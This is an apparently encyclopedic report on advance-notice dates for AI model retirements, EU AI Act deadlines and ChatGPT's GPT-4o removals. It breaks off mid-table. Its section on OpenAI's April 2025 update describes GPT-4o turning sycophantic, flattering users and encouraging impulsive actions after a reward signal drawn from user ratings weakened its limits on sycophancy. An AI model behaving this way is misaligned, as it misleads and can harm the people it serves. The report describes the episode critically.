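# Pre-announced dates for safety-relevant changes to deployed AI systems

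## What a pre-announced date is and who has to act on it

A pre-announced date is a day, made public in advance, on which an AI system already in use will change or a legal duty concerning it will take effect. AI developers set such dates when they withdraw an old model or close a feature to a group of users. Legislators set them when they specify in a law the day its duties begin to apply. Between the announcement and that day, customers may rewrite their software or fail to, firms may watch what their rivals do, users may protest, and legislators sometimes change their minds.

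"Safety-relevant" changes here include replacing one model with another, because the new model refuses different requests and makes different mistakes, and a business that tested its product with the old model has not tested it with the new one. They also include restrictions on who may use a system, added safeguards, and legal duties. A change can be safety-relevant whatever its motive. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, retires old models to free computing capacity for new ones, but *Model deprecations*, the page where it publishes shutdown dates, lists safety risks among the downsides of retirement.

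Up to four parties may have to act on a pre-announced date. The developer makes the model. The business customer builds a product on it, usually through an API (application programming interface), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. The end user uses the product. The regulator, if there is one, supervises and can punish.

### From announcement to enforcement

The simplest case is a model's retirement, or shutdown, when the provider stops serving the model. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic told business customers that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. The January date is the effective date, when a change or duty starts to apply. The 60 days before it are the notice period, which is the minimum Anthropic promises for publicly released models.

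The old model keeps working during the notice period. Anthropic emails customers who are using it on the Claude API and recommends a replacement. The customer has to find every place where its software calls the old model, test the replacement and change the model name in its code before the effective date, when requests to the old model start to fail. End users don't have to do anything, but they will notice if the customer misses the date and the product breaks, and they may notice different answers even if the customer switches on time. No regulator takes part, and none is needed, because the old model stops working whether or not customers have switched. Amazon sets its own dates for customers who use Claude through its cloud service, Amazon Bedrock, so they have to look those up separately.

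A shutdown can make software fail or switch it to a different model. When Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 9 March 2026, it pointed the old name to a successor model. Software that used the old name kept running, but on a model that the software's owner might never have tested.

A legal duty takes more steps to come into effect. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires providers of systems that generate sound, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the Council of the EU's recitals to a later amendment. But in EU law, duties often bind only from a later "date of application", which is another name for the effective date. Article 113 of the *EU AI Act* set the general date of application at 2 August 2026, which gave everyone concerned two years' notice.

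Developers had those two years to build the marking. Some business customers had the same duty, perhaps without expecting it. Data Protection Report, a legal blog, points out that an organisation with a chatbot under its own brand counts as a provider, although most will depend on whatever marking their model supplier offers. The European Commission published guidelines, and member states were supposed to set up national market surveillance authorities to enforce the Act. End users had nothing to do before the effective date, when they or their software could begin looking for the marks.

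The marking duty began to bind for new systems on 2 August 2026, but providers of older systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply. This extra time after the effective date, given to systems already in use, is called a grace period. The rule that determines who gets it is an exemption for existing systems, which needs a cut-off date. According to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator, the deferral covers systems placed on the market before 2 August 2026. Some exemptions have no end date and last until the provider changes the system. The grace period for marking came from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on 24 July, nine days before the duty was due to bind.

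The last step is the enforcement date, from which an authority may investigate and fine. For the marking duty, the authorities' powers also legally began on 2 August 2026, but Data Protection Report expected most member states to miss the deadline for setting up an authority that could use them. For general-purpose AI models (the Act's term for models that can perform many different tasks and be built into many products), the legislators deliberately set the enforcement date later than the date the duties applied. Providers' duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the article on fines applied only from the Act's general application date a year later.

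During that year, between the effective date and the enforcement date, a provider that ignores a duty breaks the law but can't yet be fined for it. People often call this a grace period too, although ignoring a duty during an actual grace period breaks no law. Specialists also lose track of these dates. Data Protection Report's main text correctly puts the Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems in December 2027 and August 2028, but its closing timeline puts them in 2026.

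### Fixed dates and conditional dates

All the dates so far are fixed calendar dates. A conditional date arrives when a stated event occurs, such as the publication of a technical standard. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used both kinds when it wound down fine-tuning, a service that lets customers train their own variant of a model on their own examples. The remaining customers cannot start new training after 6 January 2027, but they can keep using their existing variants until OpenAI retires the underlying model.

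A conditional date is attractive when compliance depends on something that isn't ready. Providers of high-risk systems, for instance, were waiting for overdue standards that would tell them how to comply. But nobody can plan a budget or a test schedule around an event with no date. In the Omnibus, the EU settled on fixed dates for the high-risk duties, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

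Many published dates are lower bounds. Anthropic promises to retire Claude Opus 5.5 "not sooner than" 22 September 2027, so customers know how long they can count on the model but not when it will be retired. Google's *Gemini deprecations* likewise describes its shutdown dates as the earliest possible ones. The June 2026 version listed 16 October 2026 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 18 September Google announced that the 2.5 models were not deprecated after all and would stay available "until further notice", but only to customers who had already used them. Those who had rushed to move by October had not needed to.

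### Pinned versions and silent changes

A provider can also change a system without telling anyone. Business customers protect themselves against this by using a pinned version, which is a specific model version that the application requests by name, usually one that includes a date. In the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, a user quotes OpenAI's 2023 explanation that this is needed because a new model may improve on most measures and still get worse at some tasks.

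The alternative is an alias, a name that automatically points to whichever version the provider currently prefers. Google updates its "latest" aliases at every new release and promises two weeks' notice by email, so customers get a conditional date with a short notice period. OpenAI lists each update to "chat-latest" in its *Changelog* on the day it happens, and recommends a different model there for finished products.

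It can be hard to tell from a model's name whether it is an alias or a pinned version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that a Claude name without a date is an alias for some older models but a pinned version from the 4.6 generation onwards. In the OpenAI forum thread *Clarification needed*, a business customer had received notice that gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 would be shut down. The notice had reached the right person in good time, but the customer didn't know what to do because they couldn't tell whether the undated name gpt-5-mini would keep working. OpenAI lists both names for shutdown on 11 December 2026.

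Pinning also has limits. Anthropic keeps a pinned model's weights (the numbers learned in training) fixed, but reserves the right to change the systems around them, including the safety classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers. It says these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. A safeguard may therefore become stricter or looser without a pre-announced date. A specific model name doesn't guarantee notice either. On 8 October 2026, eight weeks after the general release of Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google declared the model deprecated and said in the same changelog entry that requests for it were already going to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The changelog has no earlier warning.

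### Why a common date can help

A pre-announced date gives people time to prepare. It can also help firms that already have enough time but lack the confidence to act. Suppose two competing firms could each add a costly safeguard, such as an age check that turns some customers away. If both add it, neither loses customers to the other, and both avoid a scandal that would hurt the whole industry. If only one adds it, that firm bears the cost and loses customers, and the scandal may still happen. In the table, the first number in each cell is Firm A's payoff and the second is Firm B's, in arbitrary units.

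| | Firm B adds the safeguard | Firm B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A adds the safeguard** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Firm A waits** | 3, 1 | 3, 3 |

A does best to add the safeguard if B adds it (4 rather than 3) and to wait if B waits (3 rather than 1). Adding together and waiting together are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or assurance game. *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt* (Avramopoulos, 2016) uses the term "coordination failure" for cases where the players end up in the worse equilibrium. Two firms that both wait may each prefer that both have the safeguard.

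Each firm holds back because it doubts that the other will act. If A thinks that B will act with probability *p*, adding the safeguard is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A, and waiting is worth 3 whatever B does. So A should act only if *p* is at least two thirds. A common date can raise *p* above that threshold without changing any payoffs, because it gives each firm a reason to expect the other to move on the same day. This effect is fragile, because a firm that expects the date to slip has a reason to wait. The EU's and Colorado's postponed rules raise the same problem.

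The argument also depends on the payoffs. If a firm that waits alone picks up its rival's lost customers and earns 5, waiting is better even for a firm that is certain its rival will act, and a date by itself achieves nothing. A penalty of more than 1 for missing the date would restore the reason to comply, but that requires an authority that can impose it.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a model in which the situation AI developers face depends on how likely an unsafe firm is to lose its earnings in a disaster. Two firms that always develop safely earn 59 each. If one firm always develops unsafely and the other always develops safely, the unsafe firm earns 121.6 unless disaster wipes out its earnings, and the safe firm earns 5.4. When the chance of disaster is below about 0.515, the only equilibrium between these two strategies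 is for both firms to be unsafe. Above about 0.921, the only equilibrium is for both to be safe. Between those values the game is a stag hunt, and only there could a shared date change the outcome without any penalty.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) addresses the same risk, that a rival will press ahead if one firm slows down, but studies a different remedy. The leading firm races to a chosen distance beyond what current safety work can handle, then pauses until either safety work or its rival catches up. In the terms used above, that pause ends on a conditional date. This restraint is easier to sustain when safety work advances quickly and when firms care more about the future. Neither model includes a publicly announced calendar date, so they support the reasoning behind common dates but don't measure their effects.

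### The price of notice

A longer notice period keeps the old system running for longer, which does more harm the more dangerous the system is. If a developer knows that a model harms some of its users and announces a shutdown in six months, those users face six more months of harm. Another day of notice is worth giving as long as the disruption it prevents exceeds the harm the old system does that day. A long notice period may do almost no harm if the model is merely old, but even two weeks may be too long if it is dangerous. Retiring a model can also carry risks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and in those cases acting too quickly can do harm as well.

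OpenAI promises business customers at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialised variants, while preview models may get as little as two weeks. These periods apply "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". OpenAI doesn't say what would count as such a concern, so customers can't know in advance when they will get less notice. For people who use ChatGPT directly, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* of 28 May 2026 gave 90 days' warning for o3 and 30 days for GPT-4.5, with no change to the API. The record of API retirements offers some measurements of whether longer notice makes business customers move in time.

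Announcing a date also lets people act before it, sometimes in ways the announcer doesn't want. Users can organise to stop the change. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes a movement to preserve that model. A firm can bring a product to market early so that it counts as an existing system, and customers can rush to use a service before it ends. On 7 May 2026, the day it announced the wind-down of its fine-tuning service, OpenAI shut out every organisation that had never used the service and gave only established customers until January. Splitting the dates this way gives notice to those who depend on a system without letting newcomers rush in.

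### What to ask of each case

The seven cases below run from 2024 to 2026 and range from a company's voluntary ban on open-ended chat for minors to statutes that carry fines. The same questions apply to each. Who had to act by the date, which is often not the party that announced it? How much notice did they have between the first public announcement and the effective date? How many were ready? What happened when the date arrived, or when someone moved it?

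The question about readiness is the hardest to answer. A provider can see which customers still call an old model but seldom publishes the number, and a regulator may not know which firms a duty covers. Unless someone has counted, there is no measured effect, and the payoff table or the incentive to launch early can show at most that an effect is plausible.

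## API model retirements: whether applications move before the shutdown

Most applications seem to replace a retired model only after it has stopped working. In *When the Model Retires*, a September preprint, Kim (2026) searched open-source code for projects that had replaced a retired model and estimated that 82% of the replacements came after the shutdown date. Kim also concluded that longer notice makes late replacements much less common. The evidence for the first finding is fairly good, but the second depends heavily on a single case, in which OpenAI retired a programming interface rather than a model.

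### How much notice customers get

OpenAI's minimum notice of six months for generally available models is about three times Anthropic's 60 days, but actual notice periods vary more than these minimums imply. Anthropic gave 181 days' notice for Claude 2 in January 2025 and 189 days for Claude 3 Opus that June. Since August 2025, its notice periods have ranged from 60 to 114 days. The most recent retirement was Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 30 November 2026, after 61 days' notice.

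OpenAI has given less notice than its own policy's minimum. On 14 October 2026, it announced that it would remove GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from the API three months later, on 14 January 2027. Its list of shutdowns doesn't cite the policy's exception for safety or compliance concerns. OpenAI had already removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, but that change didn't affect the API (OpenAI, 2026).

Google makes the weakest commitments. The dates it lists for stable models are the earliest they could be shut down, and Kim puts its minimum notice for previews at two weeks. Yet on 26 February 2026, Google gave only 11 days' notice that it would shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In June it gave 15 days' notice for three stable versions of its video generator, Veo. Until then, it had listed their shutdown as "coming soon".

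Google changed the shutdown date for Gemini 2.5 both before and after it withdrew the 16 October date. In the forum thread *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models for gemini-2.5-flash and gemini-2.5-pro*, a company that used both models in production cited a date of 17 June 2026. It wanted to move early, but the newer models were still previews. Google said on 2 November that requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash would go to newer models from 1 December, according to *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot, a site that collects software announcements. This gave customers who had relied on September's promise of access "until further notice" 29 days to prepare, while those who had hurried to leave by October had moved about six weeks early.

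### What happens to requests on the day

On Anthropic's API, a request to a retired model returns a 404 ("not found") error. Google describes the same result on Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses. The part of the application that needs the model then fails, unless the programmers planned for the error.

Google sometimes reroutes requests instead on the Gemini API, its service for individual developers and smaller firms. It did this for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Rerouting avoids the 404, but the application may still fail. In the November notice, Google said it would send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash and charge Gemini 3.8 Flash prices. It also warned of changes that could break existing code, such as different rules for calling outside functions.

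A model's retirement date can depend on where the customer buys it. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and sets its own retirement dates. According to Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a third-party tracker, Microsoft set standard Azure deployments of GPT-4o to retire on 31 March 2026 and moved the retirement of other deployment types to 1 October. On OpenAI's own API, two versions of GPT-4o run until 14 January 2027. Microsoft planned to start upgrading the standard deployments automatically on 9 March, so an application's model could change three weeks before its retirement date.

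Google's retirement dates differ between its services. In the thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer had found a retirement date of 20 October 2026 for the model on Vertex AI but no shutdown date on the Gemini API. The customer ran large batches of requests through a fine-tuned version and had no equivalent to move to, because Google didn't support batch processing with fine-tuned versions of its newer models. Google also stops new users from building on a Vertex AI model a month before it retires.

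Notices don't always reach the people who need them. Anthropic tells customers on cloud platforms, including platforms it operates itself, to look up their retirement dates rather than rely on email. Kim points out that emails go to the account that created the access key, and that account may belong to a contractor who has left. Several projects in the study learned of a retirement when their requests returned a 404 error.

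### How Kim counted late migrations

Programmers on GitHub save each change to their code as a "commit", which has a date and a short message. Kim ran 22 searches that combined the names of retired models with words such as "deprecated" and "migrate", and found 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects from 2024 to 2026. Kim compared these with the retirement dates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published, and matched 5,139 commits to an official retirement. For 3,933 of those, the shutdown had already happened by the time of the study, so Kim could tell whether the commit came before or after it.

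Two researchers from Kim's group independently read 300 of the matched commits, 50 from before and 50 from after the shutdown for each provider. They judged that only 62% moved an application away from the retired model. Others updated a catalogue of models or moved an application *to* the model that was later retired.

False matches were more common before the shutdown, so the raw count made projects look better prepared than they were. Kim corrected for this by giving each commit a weight equal to the share of genuine migrations in its group. Google's figures show how much this matters. In the raw data, 47% of commits came after the shutdown. The genuine share was about 48% for those commits and 24% for the earlier ones. The corrected late share is therefore

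(0.47 × 0.48) / (0.47 × 0.48 + 0.53 × 0.24) ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

Across all three providers, the correction raises the late share from 72% to 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%. The share is 89% for Anthropic, 66% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. In the raw data, the median migration came 39 days after the shutdown.

A late migration doesn't always mean that something broke. The two researchers classed 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs to a working product, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a fault, and 14% as tidying up. Some projects were probably not in use, and some may have stopped calling the model earlier and cleaned up the code later. In the abstract, Kim describes the 82% as committed "after the application had started failing", which these labels don't fully support. About a third of all genuine migrations (82% × 40%) appear to have been visible repairs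 after a shutdown. The true figure could be higher, because programmers don't always describe the fault they are fixing.

The method has biases in both directions. It misses projects that never replaced the model, and including them would make readiness look worse. But it also misses teams that upgraded to a better model without mentioning the old one. Kim excluded changes made more than 30 days before the announcement, and one of the search terms, "model_not_found", is an error message, which skews the sample towards applications that had already failed. The study covers only public code. A bank with a team responsible for its suppliers may do much better than a student's side project, so the 82% isn't an estimate for businesses in general.

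### Which projects were late

Popular projects were late about as often as obscure ones. After Kim removed projects that looked like model catalogues, 80% to 82% of projects were late at every level of popularity, measured by GitHub stars.

Experience with earlier retirements didn't help much either. Kim found 85 projects that had been through at least two. The share that were late was 73% at the first retirement and 73% at later ones, though fixes came sooner after the later shutdowns, at a median of 22 days rather than 45. With so few projects, the confidence interval for the change in the late share runs from a 13-point fall to a 13-point rise, so projects may still have improved moderately with experience.

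Some developers route their requests through an extra layer of software that makes it easier to swap one model for another, though someone still has to notice the shutdown date. Only 3% of the migrations were in code that already had such a layer, and 70% of those were late, about the same share as among the rest.

Migration took little work for the 78% of applications that only sent prompts to a model and used the answers, with a median of six added lines of code. Applications that let the model use tools needed 63 lines, and those built on a fine-tuned model needed 693, because fine-tuning doesn't carry over to a new base model. In 94% of migrations the programmers had to edit the source code, which means they had written the model's name there rather than in a settings file.

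A six-line change doesn't take six months, so lack of time can't explain most of the delay. More likely, nobody was watching for the date, or the team had more urgent work while the old model still ran. Customers rarely leave a provider over a retirement. Only 8% of migrations that named a destination went to a different provider, and the share was no higher when something had broken.

Late fixes also arrived slowly. Only 9% came within a week of the shutdown, 27% within a month and 55% within three months.

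### Whether longer notice helps

Kim compared late shares across retirements with different notice periods. The shares in this table are raw, without the correction for false matches.

| Retired model or interface | Provider | Notice (days) | Commits | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Anthropic | 60 | 218 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 61 | 92 | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Anthropic | 62 | 308 | 97% |
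| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 62 | 750 | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 76 | 335 | 91% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 114 | 53 | 98% |
| DALL-E 2 and 3 | OpenAI | 179 | 37 | 81% |
| GPT-4 Turbo Preview | OpenAI | 181 | 85 | 59% |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 182 | 29 | 79% |
| GPT-4 Vision Preview | OpenAI | 183 | 113 | 97% |
| GPT-4o Realtime Preview | OpenAI | 234 | 105 | 71% |
| Assistants API | OpenAI | 365 | 217 | 14% |

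Kim fitted a logistic regression to estimate how the odds of late migration change with the notice period. The odds are the chance that a migration is late divided by the chance that it isn't, so if 89% of migrations are late, the odds are 0.89/0.11, or about 8.1. With the correction for false matches, the coefficient on the natural logarithm of the notice period is −1.36, so if notice grows from *a* days to *b* days, the odds are multiplied by (*b*/*a*)^−1.36.

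Even if Kim's estimate is right, tripling Anthropic's minimum notice from 60 to 180 days would leave about 64% of migrations late. It would multiply the odds of a late migration by 3^−1.36, or about 0.22, lowering them from 8.1 to about 1.8.

The table suggests a weaker effect over that range. The six Claude retirements, with 60 to 114 days' notice, average a late share of about 89%. The five OpenAI retirements with 179 to 234 days' notice average 77%. A line through those two averages has a coefficient of about −0.9, compared with the −1.52 that Kim gets from the raw data with the Assistants API included. Weighting each retirement by its number of commits shrinks the coefficient to about −0.5.

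Even that smaller difference may be due to the companies' customers rather than the length of notice, because all the shorter notices are Anthropic's and all the longer ones are OpenAI's. Within each company, there is no clear relationship between notice and late share. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest notice of the Claude models and the highest late share. Four OpenAI retirements had 179 to 183 days' notice, and their late shares ranged from 59% to 97%. Anthropic's retirements with about six months' notice could have helped separate the two explanations, but they aren't in the table, which covers only events with at least 20 commits.

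Kim's standard error of 0.09 understates the regression's uncertainty because it allows for repeated commits from one project but otherwise treats projects as independent evidence about notice. Every project that left Claude 3 Haiku had the same 60 days' notice, for example, so there are only about a dozen notice periods to compare. When Kim compared whole retirements, the rank correlation between notice and late share across 13 events was −0.53 (p = 0.06), which is suggestive at best.

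The strong effect therefore depends heavily on the Assistants API, which OpenAI shut down on 26 August 2026 after a year's notice. Kim's text gives the API's late share as 13%. The API was an endpoint, an address to which software sends a particular kind of request, and leaving it meant rewriting part of the application. Kim acknowledges that the need for a rewrite may itself have encouraged people to plan. A rewrite is harder to put off until something breaks than a six-line change is.

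The 13% late share is also probably too low, because Kim collected the data only about four weeks after the shutdown. If late fixes for the Assistants API arrive at the same pace as those in the study as a whole, only about 27% of them had appeared by then, and the late share will eventually be a little over a third, which would still be the lowest in the table. A year's notice may well help with a change that needs a rewrite, but there is little evidence that extending notice from two months to six helps much with an ordinary model retirement.

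### Gemini 2.0 Flash, a date that moved

In mid-2025, Google listed 5 February 2026 as the Vertex AI retirement date for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The firm date for the Gemini API was 31 March 2026 until Google moved it to 1 June. Kim treats the move as a small natural experiment. If developers work towards deadlines, migrations should rise as 31 March approaches, drop when the date moves and rise again before 1 June.

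Kim found that the rate at which projects left the model barely changed from February to July, staying between 23 and 29 commits a week. It fell from 28.5 to 23.5 in the four weeks after the postponement became known. In the week after the actual shutdown, it was 1.3 times its earlier level. After the shutdowns of Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Opus 4.1, the number of fixes rose to 25 times its earlier level.

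This fits the idea that people ignore a date they expect to move, but there are more ordinary explanations. Kim's searches kept only the first 200 to 300 results for each period, and Kim says the Gemini 2.0 Flash retirement was the most likely to have hit that limit. A cap on results flattens peaks, so it could hide the rush the comparison was meant to detect. False matches were also most common for Google. Kim can't tell whether Google switched the model off gradually or whether these projects depended on it less.

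The timing is uncertain too. Kim dates the postponement to early March, but Google announced the June date in its release notes on 18 February, so some of the weeks Kim counts as "before" came after the announcement. Developers may not have noticed it immediately, and one developer in the thread *Gemini 2.0 flash discontinuation date* was unsure whether the new date was an extension or a mistake in the documentation. Without a similar model whose date stayed the same for comparison, the small dip is weak evidence that postponement slows migration.

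### Why late migration matters for safety

A replacement model needs fresh testing, which is harder after the shutdown. OpenAI advises customers to send representative requests to both the old and new models and compare the answers before switching. After the shutdown, a customer can make this comparison only if it saved earlier answers or can pay OpenAI for dedicated access to the old model, which is available in some cases. A customer whose product is down is also likely to be rushed.

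Few of the projects in Kim's study showed signs of careful testing. Only 4.5% of commit messages mentioned an evaluation or regression suite, a set of tests that a team reruns after each change to check whether anything has got worse. About 16% of migrations changed a test file. Some teams will have tested without recording it. Late migrations plausibly get less testing than early ones, but Kim doesn't compare the two on this point either.

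Changing the model name isn't always enough to get an application working again. Newer Claude models, for example, reject requests that set the "temperature", which controls how random the answers are, to anything but its default. If an application relied on a low temperature for consistent answers, its developers have to find and test another way to get them.

Unnoticed failures can be worse than an outage. The two researchers found them in 14 of 180 genuine migrations (8%). In these cases, the application caught the error from the retired model and kept running, for example by showing an apology or returning an empty result. In one project, a feature for identifying breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time.

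The same habit would be dangerous in a safety filter. In October 2025 OpenAI shut down its text-moderation models, which developers used to screen text for harmful content. If an application treated an error from the filter as "nothing harmful found", the shutdown would have switched off its screening while everything else seemed to work. Kim doesn't report a case like this, but the empty results show that some programmers write code that way. Kim recommends that applications fail visibly when a model stops responding.

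### OpenAI's shutdowns of October and December 2026

On 22 April 2026, OpenAI issued what Kim calls the largest deprecation notice to date, giving customers 184 days before the shutdown on 23 October. The models listed for that date in OpenAI's *Deprecations* included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, the original version of GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and o4-mini, along with many fine-tuned versions.

The notice caused some confusion. Developers in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* said the email listed a model that OpenAI had already shut down in March. According to a correction in the thread, a search model on the original list would stay available. A speech model due to be shut down in July disappeared from OpenAI's page and then reappeared. By then, one developer had chosen another supplier. OpenAI later recorded the speech model as shut down on 23 July, but in November it was on the list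 again, with a shutdown date of 6 January 2027.

Customers who started early also saw the recommended replacement change. In June, OpenAI recommended replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5.5. By August it recommended GPT-5.6 Sol, although teams that had already tested GPT-5.5 could still use it. When OpenAI shut down several GPT-4 previews on 26 March 2026, it suggested GPT-5 or GPT-4.1 as replacements. Customers who chose GPT-5 have to move again by 11 December, and those who chose GPT-4.1 by 14 January. Part of the delay that Kim measured may therefore be sensible, since a team that waits until shortly before the deadline can avoid testing two replacements, but waiting past the deadline has no such benefit.

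By 18 November, OpenAI no longer listed the October models among its upcoming shutdowns, which suggests that the shutdown went ahead as planned. OpenAI did not say how many customers were still using the models when they were shut down. Kim's study was finished before the shutdown and leaves these models out of its timing results.

On 11 June, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-5 and its mini, nano and pro versions, as well as o3 and o3-pro, on 11 December, 183 days later. If the five earlier OpenAI models in Kim's table are a guide, most of the open-source projects that will eventually replace GPT-5 had not yet done so by 4 December, a week before the shutdown. This extrapolates from older and less widely used models, and nobody has published a count for GPT-5.

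OpenAI was also closing Evals, its platform for testing models, which was a problem for customers who had left their testing until the end. It had scheduled existing tests to become read-only on 31 October and the platform to shut down on 30 November, 11 days before GPT-5 did. OpenAI recommended a separate tool, Promptfoo, so some customers had to replace their tests and their model at the same time.

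OpenAI has since made models' shutdown dates readable by software through its API, so a company can set up an automatic warning that doesn't depend on anyone opening an email. Kim suggests a similar check that would stop programmers from releasing code that names a model close to retirement. Either would address the clearest problem in the study, which is that projects with enough time still miss the date.

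The January shutdown will allow a better test of the effect of notice than Kim's data does. OpenAI will have retired two models five weeks apart, GPT-5 with six months' notice and GPT-4.1 with three. Comparing their late shares would remove the differences between OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers, although people who have stayed with GPT-4.1 this long may be unusually reluctant to leave it.

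## GPT-4o in ChatGPT: two removals, with and without notice

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice, without notice on 7 August 2025 and with 15 days' notice on 13 February 2026. Unlike the API customers who missed their shutdown dates, ChatGPT users had no code to rewrite, because OpenAI automatically moved their conversations to newer models. Many still protested. OpenAI restored the model for paying users within days of the first removal, but did not restore it after the second, even though users posted more protests around that one.

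OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other model except the original. OpenAI repeatedly changed the model during that time without changing its name, and one of those changes went badly wrong.

### The sycophantic update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

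OpenAI trains its models partly by having them answer prompts, scoring the answers with several "reward signals" and adjusting the models so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, combined with other changes that had each looked beneficial, weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

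OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the problem. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

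OpenAI gave users no warning of the update or the rollback. It hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Its release note of 25 April described better memory and problem-solving, along with subtle changes that made the model more proactive. OpenAI then promised to announce future updates to ChatGPT's models, subtle or not. Few people would have wanted advance notice of the rollback, since waiting would have kept them on the flattering version longer.

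### Removed in August 2025 and restored within days

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no notice period. Each account lost the old models as soon as it received GPT-5, and GPT-5 answered when users reopened old GPT-4o conversations. The API didn't change.

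OpenAI wanted to replace a confusing menu of models with GPT-5, which would choose automatically between quick answers and longer reasoning. Willison thought that under the old menu, many people had stayed on GPT-4o because it was the default and so had missed a year of improvements. But some people had good reasons to prefer it. One Reddit user he quoted relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration and roleplay and found GPT-5 different enough to disrupt their work. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* includes a post with 10,000 upvotes in which another Reddit user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression.

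Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 8 August that Plus subscribers would get GPT-4o back while OpenAI watched how much they used it. By 12 August it was available by default on every paid plan, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again, but didn't say how many days. He later admitted that OpenAI had botched the GPT-5 launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

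A technical fault added to the anger over the lack of notice. Willison (2025) reproduced a post in which Altman said that GPT-5's automatic switch had failed for part of launch day, making the new model seem much less capable than it was. Some users therefore compared GPT-4o with a malfunctioning replacement. A notice period with both models available would have let them keep using GPT-4o until the switch was repaired.

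OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for people who paid. Free users lost it in August 2025 for good, without a day's notice.

### Routing sensitive conversations to other models

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would "soon" send some sensitive conversations, such as those where its software detected signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI explained in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that, in its tests, these models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

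OpenAI announced the change without giving a date for it. In late September, GPT-4o users complained that some replies seemed to come from a different model. On 27 September, 25 days after the announcement, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI had started testing the system. He said that ChatGPT switched models temporarily, for individual messages, and would name the active model if the user asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). A user who had missed the announcement had to suspect a switch before knowing to ask.

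On 3 October OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, to recognise distress better. OpenAI judged that it now handled conversations involving distress as well as the reasoning model, and began sending them to GPT-5 Instant instead. In December OpenAI stopped routing sensitive queries to reasoning models, partly because it considered the newer GPT-5.2 Instant better equipped for them, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI defaults free users to cheapest model to cut back on costs*.

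Routing was a way to keep GPT-4o available while reducing the risk from the conversations that worried OpenAI most. For people who valued the model for emotional support, routing was close to a partial removal because it replaced GPT-4o in the conversations they valued it for. When OpenAI announced these changes, it gave no figures on how often it switched models or whether people in distress fared better as a result.

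### The notice of 29 January 2026

OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Fifteen days does not seem like "plenty of notice", and it is much shorter than the six months OpenAI normally promises API customers. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users more time in later retirements, such as o3's, and let paying users keep GPT-5.3 Instant for three months after it stopped being the default, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

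GPT-4o's final date depended on how a customer used it.

| Customer | End of access to GPT-4o | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Free ChatGPT users | 7 August 2025 | None |
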